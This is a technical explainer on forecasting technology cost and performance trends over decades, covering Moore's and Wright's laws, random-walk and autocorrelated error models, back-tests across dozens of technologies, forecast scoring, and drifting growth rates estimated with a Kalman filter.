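# Forecasting technology trends over decades when the growth rate itself can change

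## What is a technology trend forecast, and how is its uncertainty judged?

A technology trend forecast projects the cost or performance of a technology by extending its past rate of improvement. The best-known example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers later found roughly exponential improvement in many other products, including hard drives, plastics and solar panels, but the rates varied widely and some products did not improve this way. The inflation-adjusted price of coal, for example, has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, as Farmer and Lafond report in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a study of cost records for dozens of technologies.

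A single projected number is of little use for planning without an estimate of how wrong it may be. Forecasters often issue a forecast distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and quote a range from it. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Such a range can be fairly narrow over a few years, but it is much harder to get right over decades, because small errors in the growth rate compound and the rate may change after the forecast is made.

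### Trends in logarithms

If a measure of a technology improves by a constant percentage each year, it follows a curve that keeps getting steeper, or flatter if the measure is a cost. Its natural logarithm follows a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, the average yearly change in the logarithm. A growth rate of 0.35 means an increase of 42% a year, or a doubling about every two years. A falling cost has a negative growth rate.

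Logarithms also express errors relative to the cost, so a cost 10% above trend counts the same whether the product costs $1,000 or $1. Successive errors can be added together. This lets researchers compare technologies that improve slowly with those that improve quickly.

In its general form, Moore's law makes cost depend on time alone:

ln *p*(*t*) = ln *p*(0) + *μt*

Here *p*(*t*) is the cost in year *t* and *μ* is the growth rate. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production, replaces time with experience:

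ln *p*(*t*) = ln *p*(0) + *ω* ln *x*(*t*)

In this formula, *x*(*t*) is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level, and *ω* is a fixed number. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated *ω* at −0.38 for solar modules. Each doubling of cumulative production then multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or 0.77, a fall of 23%.

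The two laws give the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially. Cumulative solar production grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.32 a year. Multiplying that by −0.38 gives −0.12, the same growth rate that Lafond and colleagues measured directly from the cost data. The forecasts diverge when production slows down. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, point out that at current rates of deployment solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so deployment must slow. They project a median solar electricity cost in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment. Both laws have outperformed several alternatives in tests on about 60 technologies, but Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the choice between them an open question.

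### A running example

One imaginary technology is enough to compare the methods. It has a record of 20 yearly changes in performance, with an average growth rate of 0.35. Each year's change differs from the growth rate by an amount called a shock, and the standard deviation of these shocks, called the volatility, is 0.10. The forecast is for 20 years ahead.

At 0.35 a year, the logarithm grows by 7 over twenty years, so the median forecast is an improvement of e^7, or about 1,100-fold. If the forecast error in logarithms is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, then 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645*s* of the median. In ordinary units, the 90% range is the median multiplied or divided by e^(1.645*s*). With *s* = 0.5, this factor is 2.3 and the range is about 480-fold to 2,500-fold. With *s* = 1, the factor is 5.2 and the range is about 210-fold to 5,700-fold. Much of the disagreement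 between forecasting methods is about how large *s* should be.

The median is a safer central estimate than the mean here, because errors that are symmetric in logarithms are skewed in ordinary units, and a few very large outcomes pull the mean upwards. With *s* = 1, the mean is already 1.65 times the median.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, treat a forecast as a long-horizon problem when the horizon, the number of years being forecast, is large relative to the number of observations. They illustrate this with a 32-year forecast from 68 years of data, a ratio of about one half. The running example forecasts 20 years ahead from 20 years of data, a ratio of one, so it is also a long-horizon problem.

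### Where the errors come from

Future shocks would cause forecast errors even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the total error from these shocks grows more slowly than the forecast horizon.

An error in the estimated growth rate makes the forecast worse over time because it adds up every year. If the true rate in the example is 0.33 instead of 0.35, the forecast after 20 years is too high by 0.4 in logarithms, a factor of about 1.5. The estimate is also sensitive to an unusual first or last year, which changes the growth rate used for the whole projection, because the average of 20 yearly changes equals the last value minus the first, divided by 20.

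The growth rate can also change later. If the imaginary technology keeps up its 0.35 for ten years and then slows to half that rate, it ends up about 190 times better instead of 1,100 times. Even a perfect estimate of the past rate would not have prevented this error. Farmer and Lafond found several clear cases of such lasting changes, called structural breaks, in their data. They did not model these breaks, but the breaks still contributed to the forecast errors they measured.

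Finally, the model may be wrong. A forecaster might use Moore's law when cost depends on production, or treat shocks as temporary when they are permanent. The second mistake is easy to make because the traditional method fits a straight line through the logarithms of the data and assumes that each year's deviation from it is temporary. If the shocks are permanent, a forecast range based on that assumption widens too slowly with the horizon.

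Standard formulas often leave out most of these sources of uncertainty. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman gives a very similar list of four sources and says that ranges are too narrow because the formulas omit some of them. For one common family of models, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%.

### Four ways to carry the uncertainty forward

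The simplest approach, a random walk with drift, assumes a constant growth rate. Each year's change is that rate plus a random shock, and each shock permanently alters the level. The forecast range can account for future shocks and for error in the estimated growth rate, but not for later changes in the rate itself.

In a drifting-rate model, the growth rate changes by a small random amount each year. An early change affects every later year, so the forecast range widens much faster at long horizons. Some versions pull the rate back towards a long-run average, which limits how far it can drift.

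In regime-switching models, the growth rate jumps between a few values, such as a fast and a slow rate, with set probabilities. The resulting forecast distribution can be lopsided or even have two peaks. The probabilities are hard to estimate because most historical records contain few jumps.

The remaining approach is to widen the range after the model has produced it, by a factor that the forecaster either chooses by judgement or fits to past errors. In principle, this can cover every source of error at once, including unidentified ones, but it depends on past errors being a fair guide to future ones.

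### Judging a forecast distribution

It is hard to judge a forecast distribution from one outcome. An outcome outside the 90% range may mean that the range was too narrow, or it may be the one case in ten that an accurate range is expected to miss. Judging a method therefore requires many forecasts, which researchers usually get from back-tests. They choose a past date, forecast using only the data available then, and compare the result with what happened.

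Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes.

The most direct check of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. For 90% ranges, it should be about 90%. But a forecaster could reach 90% coverage with useless ranges, by making nine absurdly wide and the tenth so narrow that it misses.

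The probability integral transform uses more of the distribution by recording the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. In the running example with *s* = 0.5, the forecast gave an 11% chance to an improvement of 600-fold or less, so an actual improvement of 600-fold has a transform value of 0.11. Over many calibrated forecasts, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distributions were too narrow if the values cluster at both ends, and too wide if they cluster in the middle. If the values cluster at only one end, the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

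An even spread still does not prove that a forecast is good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve whose centre moved at random each time. One forecasting rule used the true centre. Another gave the same distribution every time, regardless of the centre, and that distribution was about 41% wider than the first rule's. Both passed the test, and so did two rules with deliberate distortions. A forecaster who gave every technology the same broad distribution might also pass without being able to tell a fast technology from a slow one.

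A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on both the forecast distribution and the outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that a rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. One proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the outcome. Another, the continuous ranked probability score, measures the gap between the whole forecast distribution and the outcome.

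Forecast ranges are usually judged by the interval score, also called the Winkler score. It equals the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest edge. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for two versions of the running example, calculated in logarithms.

| Improvement after 20 years | Transform value, *s* = 0.5 | Interval score, *s* = 0.5 | Transform value, *s* = 1 | Interval score, *s* = 1 |
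|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100-fold | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 600-fold | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 3.3 |
| 190-fold | 0.0002 | 20.2 | 0.04 | 5.4 |

The narrow forecast scores better when the outcome falls inside its range, but far worse when growth slows as in the last row. If these three outcomes were the only ones possible, the narrow forecast would have the better average score only if the 190-fold result happened less than one time in ten.

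No single score fully measures the quality of a probabilistic forecast. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial risk, notes that the interval score tests a distribution at only two points, while the continuous ranked probability score assesses the whole distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evaluation as combining proper scores with separate checks of calibration and sharpness.

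### Why back-tests contain fewer trials than they seem to

Farmer and Lafond back-tested technology forecasts by forecasting from every possible starting year to every possible later year, up to 20 years ahead. They based each forecast on the five most recent yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

Most of those forecasts overlap. A 20-year forecast from 1980 and another from 1981 share 19 future years, so a surprise in 1990 affects both. Long-range forecasts are also scarce, because many of the records are only 10 to 20 years long. The series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list allow only 121 forecasts at exactly 20 years. These cover nine technologies, and 54 of them come from one long series on American milk. At most 11 of the 121 can be chosen so that no two from the same series overlap. Even those 11 are not fully independent, since transistors and memory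 chips, for example, have much of their manufacturing technology in common.

Eleven trials provide little evidence of whether a 90% range is accurate. A range that actually contains only 80% of outcomes would still contain at least ten out of eleven about a third of the time.

Economic data have the same problem, despite much longer records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used about 150 years of data per country. For growth in output per person, they could make 78 forecasts per country at a 25-year horizon, but at most four of these did not overlap. At a 50-year horizon they could make 53, of which at most two did not overlap. They tested 68% ranges because extreme outcomes are too rare to check 90% or 95% ranges with so little data.

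Researchers can avoid treating overlapping forecasts as independent. Farmer and Lafond, and later Lafond and colleagues, generated many artificial datasets with the same series lengths as the real one, ran the same overlapping back-test on each, and checked whether the real errors looked unusual by comparison. This comparison shows how much the results could vary by chance if the model were true. It cannot make up for missing history, because if a growth rate changes only once in several decades, a handful of separate 20-year periods may include one such change or none.

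## How well does a constant growth rate with random shocks forecast?

A forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate must also assume whether shocks are temporary or permanent. Suppose the cost of a technology falls 10% below its trend. If the shock is temporary, the cost returns to the old trend the following year, but if it is permanent, the trend continues from the lower level. The two assumptions often lead to similar central forecasts but very different ranges.

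### Temporary and permanent shocks

Let *y* be the natural logarithm of cost or performance. The model with temporary shocks is a straight line plus an error for each year:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *μt* + *e*(*t*)

The model with permanent shocks is the random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *n*(*t*) is the shock in year *t*, and its standard deviation is the volatility, *K*.

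*The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) compares how forecast errors grow for a random walk and a trend line. If the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly, the error variance of the random walk grows in proportion to the horizon, while that of the trend line stays bounded. If the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate, both variances eventually grow with the square of the horizon.

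The forecast range can be much narrower if shocks are temporary than if they are permanent, as in a random walk. In the running example, the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the shocks were temporary, each yearly change would be the growth rate plus the difference between two deviations from the line, so the deviations would have a standard deviation of only 0.07. A formula in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) then gives a 90% range after 20 years of the median multiplied or divided by about 1.2, compared with 2.8 for the random walk.

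Choosing the wrong model makes the forecast range far too narrow or far too wide. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations with a growth rate of 0.025 and a volatility of 0.05. When they fitted a straight line to data that followed a random walk, the usual regression formula gave a standard error of about 0.0004 for the growth rate. The actual standard deviation of the estimates was 0.005, about twelve times as large. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to data with temporary shocks, overstated the standard error about tenfold.

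The central forecast is affected much less at long horizons. If the data follow a random walk and the horizon is as long as the record, the same paper's formulas imply that a trend line's mean squared error is only about 27% larger than that of a random walk forecast. At short horizons, the trend line can be very inaccurate because it may start far from the latest observation. With 200 observations and a forecast one year ahead, its mean squared error is about 28 times that of the random walk forecast.

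Real data do not always show which model is right. For British national income between 1870 and 1993, Clements and Hendry found that the trend line's 95% ranges were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The random walk forecast better over 25 and 50 years, but the trend line did better over 75 and 100. Most technology records are too short for the standard tests of whether shocks are permanent, but Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate cost forecasts than the trend line on average, especially at short horizons.

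### The error formula

The error variance of the random walk takes only a few steps to derive. After *τ* years, the outcome will be the current level, plus *τ* years of growth at the true rate, plus *τ* new shocks:

*y*(*t* + *τ*) = *y*(*t*) + *μτ* + *n*(*t* + 1) + … + *n*(*t* + *τ*)

The forecast is *y*(*t*) + *μ̂τ*, where *μ̂* is the estimated growth rate, the average of the last *m* yearly changes. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

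error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + *n*(*t* + 1) + … + *n*(*t* + *τ*)

The error has two parts. The future shocks are independent and each has variance *K*², so together they contribute *τK*². The estimated growth rate is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the estimation error by *τ* years multiplies its variance by *τ*², which gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Past shocks cause the estimation error and are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add up:

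error variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future good and bad years, and more past data cannot reduce it. The second comes from not knowing the growth rate. A longer estimation window reduces it, but it grows with the square of the forecast horizon. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the window.

In the running example, *τ* and *m* are both 20 and *K* is 0.10. If the forecaster knew the growth rate, the standard deviation of the error would be 0.10 × √20, or 0.45, and the 90% range would run from the median divided by 2.1 to the median multiplied by 2.1. If the rate has to be estimated, the standard deviation is 0.10 × √40, or 0.63, and the factor is 2.8. For a 40-year forecast from the same record, the factor is about 6, and two thirds of the variance comes from the estimated rate.

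The forecaster has to estimate the volatility too. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replaced the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which has heavier tails. This raises the factor in the running example from 2.8 to 3.0. The increase is much larger for a window of only five changes.

### Why the expected cost can diverge

When the estimated growth rate of a cost is negative, the median forecast keeps falling, but the expected cost (the average over all possible outcomes) can eventually rise. If the logarithm of cost is normally distributed, the expected cost is the median multiplied by e raised to half the error variance. The logarithm of the median falls in proportion to the forecast horizon, but the variance contains a term that grows with the square of the horizon. At long enough horizons, this term outweighs the fall in the median, and the expected cost rises without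 limit.

Aluminium is a good example because its cost has fallen slowly. Lafond and colleagues estimated a growth rate of −0.022 and a volatility of 0.080 from 38 yearly changes. With these estimates, the expected cost would start to rise after about 110 years. If they came from only five yearly changes, it would start to rise after about 15.

Even if the true growth rate is unlikely to be positive, the cost grows exponentially in the cases where it is, and a few enormous costs come to dominate the average. Under Student's *t* distribution, the expected cost is infinite at every horizon. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, found a similar problem in Bayesian forecasts, which give unknown parameters a probability distribution. Under one choice of starting distribution, the forecast had no finite mean even one period ahead. Farmer and Lafond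 avoided the problem by forecasting the median.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies in chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and genomics. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. About three quarters of these were chemicals.

The back-test of 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, used windows of five yearly changes. The short window was chosen to maximize the number of forecasts, not their accuracy. For a forecast 20 years ahead (*m* = 5, *τ* = 20), the two terms in the formula are 20 and 80, so four fifths of the predicted error variance comes from error in the estimated growth rate.

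Forecast errors are typically far larger for memory chips than for milk, because the cost of memory chips is much more volatile. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes, so that they could pool all the technologies. For comparison, they used simulated datasets with each technology's measured growth rate and volatility.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted value, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as expected. This gap was well outside the range that the simulations produced by chance.

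Technologies also tended to improve more slowly than forecast at long horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence of a real bias, but it came from fewer technologies. The forecast range from a random walk cannot account for this bias because the range is symmetric around the trend in logarithms.

Farmer and Lafond also found that costs that fell faster were more volatile, and the relationship was strong. Their two fitted curves imply a volatility of 0.24 to 0.29 for a technology improving at 0.35 a year. The running example has a volatility of only 0.10, so it is an unusually steady technology. At a volatility of 0.24 to 0.29, the 90% range after 20 years would extend a factor of 12 to 20 above and below the median, instead of 2.8.

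### Autocorrelated shocks

To explain the large errors, Farmer and Lafond allowed successive shocks to be related, a property called autocorrelation. In their extended model, part of each year's surprise carries over into the next year:

*n*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) + *θv*(*t* − 1)

The new surprises, *v*, are independent, and *θ* is the share of each one that carries over to the next year. If *θ* is 0.63 and the logarithm of cost falls unexpectedly by 0.10 this year, it will on average fall by an extra 0.063 next year. Good and bad years then cancel out less, so forecast errors are larger.

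For long windows and horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate the effect of autocorrelation by multiplying the error variance by (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²). This factor is about 1.5 when *θ* is 0.25 and 1.9 when *θ* is 0.63, and it never exceeds 2. The table applies Farmer and Lafond's more exact formula to the running example, with normal distributions throughout.

| Assumption | Standard deviation of error | 90% factor | 90% range after 20 years |
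|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate known, *θ* = 0 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 530-fold to 2,300-fold |
| Growth rate estimated, *θ* = 0 | 0.63 | 2.8 | 390-fold to 3,100-fold |
| Growth rate estimated, *θ* = 0.25 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 320-fold to 3,800-fold |
| Growth rate estimated, *θ* = 0.63 | 0.86 | 4.1 | 270-fold to 4,500-fold |

The records were too short to estimate *θ* reliably for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. They calculated this value in two ways. First, they estimated *θ* for each technology anyway, discarded eight extreme results, and averaged the remaining 45, weighting them by the number of forecasts. The average was 0.25, and 35 of the 45 estimates were positive. Second, they looked for the value that made the simulated forecast errors as large as the real ones, which was 0.63.

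The higher value, *θ* = 0.63, fits the errors much better. The whole distribution of errors was compatible with the model at that value, while statistical tests rejected 0.25 and rejected zero even more strongly. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match those same errors, so the fit is weaker support than it seems. Still, this single value matched the errors at almost every horizon from one to 20 years, which choosing it that way did not guarantee.

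### Is the autocorrelation real?

Some of the correlation between successive changes in cost is probably a result of averaging. Many of the records give average costs over a year, and Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk in this way makes successive changes correlated. The correlation approaches 0.25, which corresponds to a *θ* of 0.27, almost exactly the average of Farmer and Lafond's estimates for individual technologies.

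The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 needs another explanation. Farmer and Lafond also made forecasts with the extended model. The *θ* that gave the smallest errors was 0.26 for one year ahead, 0.40 for two years and 0.66 for ten. If each surprise carried over for only one year, the best value should be about the same at every horizon. The increase suggests that some influences last longer, as they would if growth rates changed. But the evidence is weak, because the extended model improved the forecasts by only a few percent at best.

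Lafond and colleagues found a similar gap in a related model. Averaging the individual estimates gave 0.19, but matching the errors gave about 0.4, and the second estimate depended on the window and the maximum horizon. They took this as a sign that the model was wrong in some way or that its parameters changed over time.

Occasional extreme shocks are a less likely explanation. When Farmer and Lafond simulated shocks with heavy tails, the errors increased mainly at short horizons, but the real errors were too large at all horizons. Differences in autocorrelation between technologies could also contribute.

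*θ* = 0.63 probably combines real autocorrelation with a correction factor fitted to past errors. This matters when forecasters use it outside the conditions of the test. Autocorrelation widens long-range forecasts by a nearly constant proportion, but if growth rates change, the correction needed should increase with the horizon. A longer window also shrinks the estimation term in the formula, even though old data may be a poor guide to the future rate. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast used *θ* = 0.63 with a window of 33 changes, although they had chosen that value using windows of five.

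### What the window test shows about changing rates

If growth rates are constant, a forecaster should use as much past data as possible, but if they change, old data eventually become misleading and a shorter window may work better. Farmer and Lafond therefore looked for changing rates indirectly, by repeating the back-test with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes. The errors kept falling as the window grew, roughly as the constant-rate model with *θ* = 0.63 predicted. The pattern was similar for windows of up to 35 changes, but only five technologies had records that long.

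This is limited evidence against large and frequent changes in growth rates. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for windows of more than 16 changes, so the mix of technologies changed as the window grew. Part of the improvement also came from estimating volatility more reliably with longer windows, because Farmer and Lafond divided the errors by that estimate. Without autocorrelation, their formula predicts that the mean squared error at 20 years falls almost sevenfold when the window grows from 4 to 16 changes. A factor of 2.7 comes from better estimates of the growth rate, and a factor of 2.6 from better estimates of volatility.

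The test could also miss slow changes in the growth rate that matter a lot over decades. Suppose the growth rate in the running example took a random step each year, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best window would then be about 17 changes, so errors would still fall as the window grew from 4 to 16. But these steps would more than double the error variance of a 20-year forecast.

The test also provides little information about rare, sudden changes. If a growth rate halves after the forecast, every window misses the change.

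Growth rates can also change when the underlying trends are steady. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into parts. Turbine costs fell by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm showed no long-term decline. As turbines become cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more and more slowly. They expect it to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who looked only at the total cost would see its growth rate gradually approach zero.

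Rates can also increase. Farmer and Lafond cite studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods, and suggest Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

### Does production data help?

Wright's law may explain changes in the growth rate. If costs depend on experience, they should fall faster when production speeds up and more slowly when it slows down. The trend might then be steadier against cumulative production than against time.

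In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used data on 62 technologies to compare six formulas that predict cost from time, cumulative production, annual production or some combination of these. For each forecast, they fitted a regression line to all earlier data. For Moore's law, this is the model with temporary shocks. They dropped one formula, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

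Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did almost as well. The differences between the formulas were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. A formula with an extra parameter did worse at long horizons, probably because it fitted accidental patterns in the data.

The errors in this back-test also grew faster with the forecast horizon than a constant growth rate would suggest. Under the random walk formula with a fixed window, doubling the horizon at most doubles the typical error. The curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to their errors implies that the typical error is about 2.5 times as large at 20 years as at 10. Changing growth rates could explain this, but so could the design of the back-test, because the longest forecasts had to start early in each record, when there were few data to fit.

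Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues point out that to tell the laws apart, they would need more cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

Lafond and colleagues made a similar comparison on 51 technologies, this time with permanent shocks. For Wright's law, they related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, and they assumed that future production was known, which it would not be in a real forecast. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law.

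They also showed mathematically why production data add so little. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If production grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, the growth of cumulative production is only about 22% as volatile as the growth of production itself. Cumulative production is therefore hard to distinguish from a steady exponential trend, and adds little information beyond the date.

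This would change if production slowed sharply. Wartime production offers some evidence, because military demand depended largely on the war rather than on falling costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), a study of American production in the Second World War, found that experience and general technological progress contributed about equally to falling costs. If that holds elsewhere, a slowdown in production would slow the fall in costs, but by less than Wright's law predicts. A forecaster would also have to add uncertainty about future production, which Lafond and colleagues left out of their error ranges.

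### The technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because they wanted to study ones that were improving. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, corn, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at an average logarithmic rate of 0.13 a year. But to judge which technologies were improving, Farmer and Lafond used the whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

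Dropping technologies with no long-term trend probably made the forecasts look somewhat better, because it removed many forecasts that would have been too optimistic. The cost of such a technology will sometimes fall for five years by chance, and a forecaster using a five-change window would extend that fall into the future. That makes it more striking that progress at long horizons tended to be slower than forecast, even in a sample that favoured technologies whose costs kept falling.

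This filter probably has little effect on fast-improving technologies. With 20 yearly changes and a volatility of 0.10, an average improvement of about 0.03 a year is enough to pass. Even a technology that improved at 0.35 a year for five years and then stopped for 15 would usually pass. Technologies without a clear trend are also not always hard to forecast. Nagy and colleagues kept refined cane sugar in their data, and its forecasts were among the most accurate.

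Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on particular technologies by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53. The pattern of errors stayed the same. This does not test the effect of the filter, because all 53 had already passed it.

How the records were collected may matter more. Nagy and colleagues included any available record that covered at least ten years without gaps. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published studies of experience curves, and warn that the sample is probably strongly biased. Researchers are more likely to publish a long cost record for a product that succeeded than for one that stalled and disappeared from the market.

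Many of the chemical records also come from one book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They end just before the oil crisis of 1973, which raised the cost of raw materials for many of those chemicals. The back-tests therefore left out an event that could have broken many of the trends at once.

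## What changes when the growth rate itself drifts?

A constant growth rate is a strong assumption for a forecast that covers decades. The drifting-rate model, which statisticians call the local linear trend, lets the rate change by a small random amount each year. These changes are hard to detect in a short record, but they can account for most of the uncertainty in a 20-year forecast.

### The model

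As before, *y* is the natural logarithm of cost or performance. Each year it changes by the current growth rate plus a shock:

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *μ*(*t*) + *n*(*t* + 1)

The growth rate then takes a random step of its own:

*μ*(*t* + 1) = *μ*(*t*) + *w*(*t* + 1)

The shocks *n* have standard deviation *K* (the volatility), and the rate steps *w* have standard deviation *q* (the step size). All shocks and steps are independent of each other.

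The model contains several simpler ones as special cases. Koopman (2016) shows in *Local Level Model*, a set of lectures on time series, that the model becomes a random walk with constant drift when the step size is zero. If the volatility is also zero, the trend is a straight line. If only the volatility is zero, the trend is a smooth curve. Koopman's version also adds a temporary measurement error to each observation, which the running example leaves out.

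### Three sources of error

The best forecast for *τ* years ahead extends today's estimated rate, because future steps are as likely to be up as down. The forecast error then has three parts:

error = *n*(*t* + 1) + … + *n*(*t* + *τ*)
 + *τ*(*μ*(*t*) − *μ̂*(*t*))
 + (*τ* − 1)*w*(*t* + 1) + (*τ* − 2)*w*(*t* + 2) + … + *w*(*t* + *τ* − 1)

The future shocks on the first line contribute *τK*² to the variance, exactly as they do with a constant rate.

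The second line is the error in today's rate, repeated for *τ* years. If the estimate of today's rate has variance *P*, this part contributes *τ*²*P*. With a constant rate, *P* was *K*²/*m*, which approaches zero as the record gets longer. When the rate drifts, *P* cannot fall below a certain level, because old data describe a rate that no longer applies.

The third line has no counterpart in the constant-rate model. A rate step at the end of the first year affects growth in all the remaining *τ* − 1 years, a step a year later affects *τ* − 2 years, and so on. The variance is *q*² multiplied by the sum of the squares from 1 to *τ* − 1, which is *τ*(*τ* − 1)(2*τ* − 1)/6. At long horizons this is close to *τ*³/3. Altogether:

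error variance = *τK*² + *τ*²*P* + *q*²*τ*(*τ* − 1)(2*τ* − 1)/6

Suppose the growth rate in the running example takes yearly steps with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sum of squares is 2,470, so future steps add 0.0004 × 2,470 = 0.99 to the forecast variance. The estimate of today's rate has a variance of 0.0022, as explained below, which adds 400 × 0.0022 = 0.88.

| Source of error after 20 years | Variance, constant rate | Variance, drifting rate |
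|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error in today's rate | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Future changes in the rate | 0 | 0.99 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.07 |

The standard deviation of the error rises from 0.63 to 1.44, and the 90% factor rises from 2.8 to 10.7. If today's estimated rate is 0.35, the median forecast is still about 1,100-fold, but the 90% range now runs from about 100-fold to 12,000-fold.

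### How a Kalman filter estimates today's rate

Each year's growth is the current rate plus a shock. When the rate drifts, recent growth is better evidence of today's rate than growth 15 years ago. But the latest year alone gives an unreliable estimate, because its shock may be much larger than any change in the rate. The Kalman filter updates an estimate each time a new observation arrives, weighting the old estimate and the new observation by their reliability. Koopman derives it for a slowly changing level observed with noise. The same derivation works here, because the growth rate is a slowly changing level and the shocks are noise.

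At the start of a year, the filter has an estimate *a* of the growth rate and a variance *p* for the error in that estimate. It then goes through four steps:

1. Observe the year's growth, *g*, and calculate the surprise, *g* − *a*. The surprise has variance *p* + *K*², because it combines the error in the estimate with the year's shock.
2. Calculate the gain, *k* = *p*/(*p* + *K*²). This is the share of the surprise's variance that comes from the error in the estimate.
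3. Move the estimate by that share of the surprise, to *a* + *k*(*g* − *a*). The variance of its error falls to *kK*².
4. Add *q*² to the variance, because the rate takes another step before the next year.

If the forecaster knows nothing about the rate beforehand, the filter starts with a very large variance. The first gain is almost 1, so the first year's growth becomes the estimate. In the running example, the gain is 0.51 in the second year and 0.35 in the third, and settles at 0.18. The variance *p* settles at 0.0022, so the standard deviation of the estimated rate is 0.047. After 20 years of data, the 90% range for today's rate is about 0.27 to 0.43, or a doubling time of 1.6 to 2.5 years.

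Suppose the estimated growth rate is 0.35 and the next year's growth is 0.45. The filter raises the estimate by 0.18 × 0.10, to 0.368. A simple average of the whole record would rise by only about 0.005. Over 20 years, the filter's revision raises the forecast by about 44%, so one unusual year can change the central forecast a lot.

Repeating these steps produces a weighted average of past growth, with weights that shrink by 18% for each year back. The most recent five years get 63% of the weight, and the most recent ten get 86%. If the step size is zero, the gain keeps falling and the filter weights every year equally, which gives the ordinary average from the constant-rate model.

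The filter needs values for the volatility and the step size before it can start, and the step size is harder to determine.

### Growth rates that return to an average

A growth rate that keeps taking independent steps can drift arbitrarily far from where it started. In the running example, its 90% range after 20 years is about 0.19 to 0.51, and the range keeps widening. Many forecasters find the resulting forecasts hard to believe. Quantargo's *sts local linear trend*, documentation for a forecasting program, warns that uncertainty about the slope compounds quickly. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2019) notes that the ranges from exponential smoothing, a closely related family of methods, also often become too wide to be informative at long horizons.

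One remedy is to pull the rate back towards a long-run average, *D*:

*μ*(*t* + 1) = *D* + *ρ*(*μ*(*t*) − *D*) + *w*(*t* + 1)

The persistence, *ρ*, is the share of a deviation that remains after a year. If *ρ* is 0.9, a deviation halves in six to seven years. If *ρ* is 1, the rate never returns and the model becomes the drifting-rate model.

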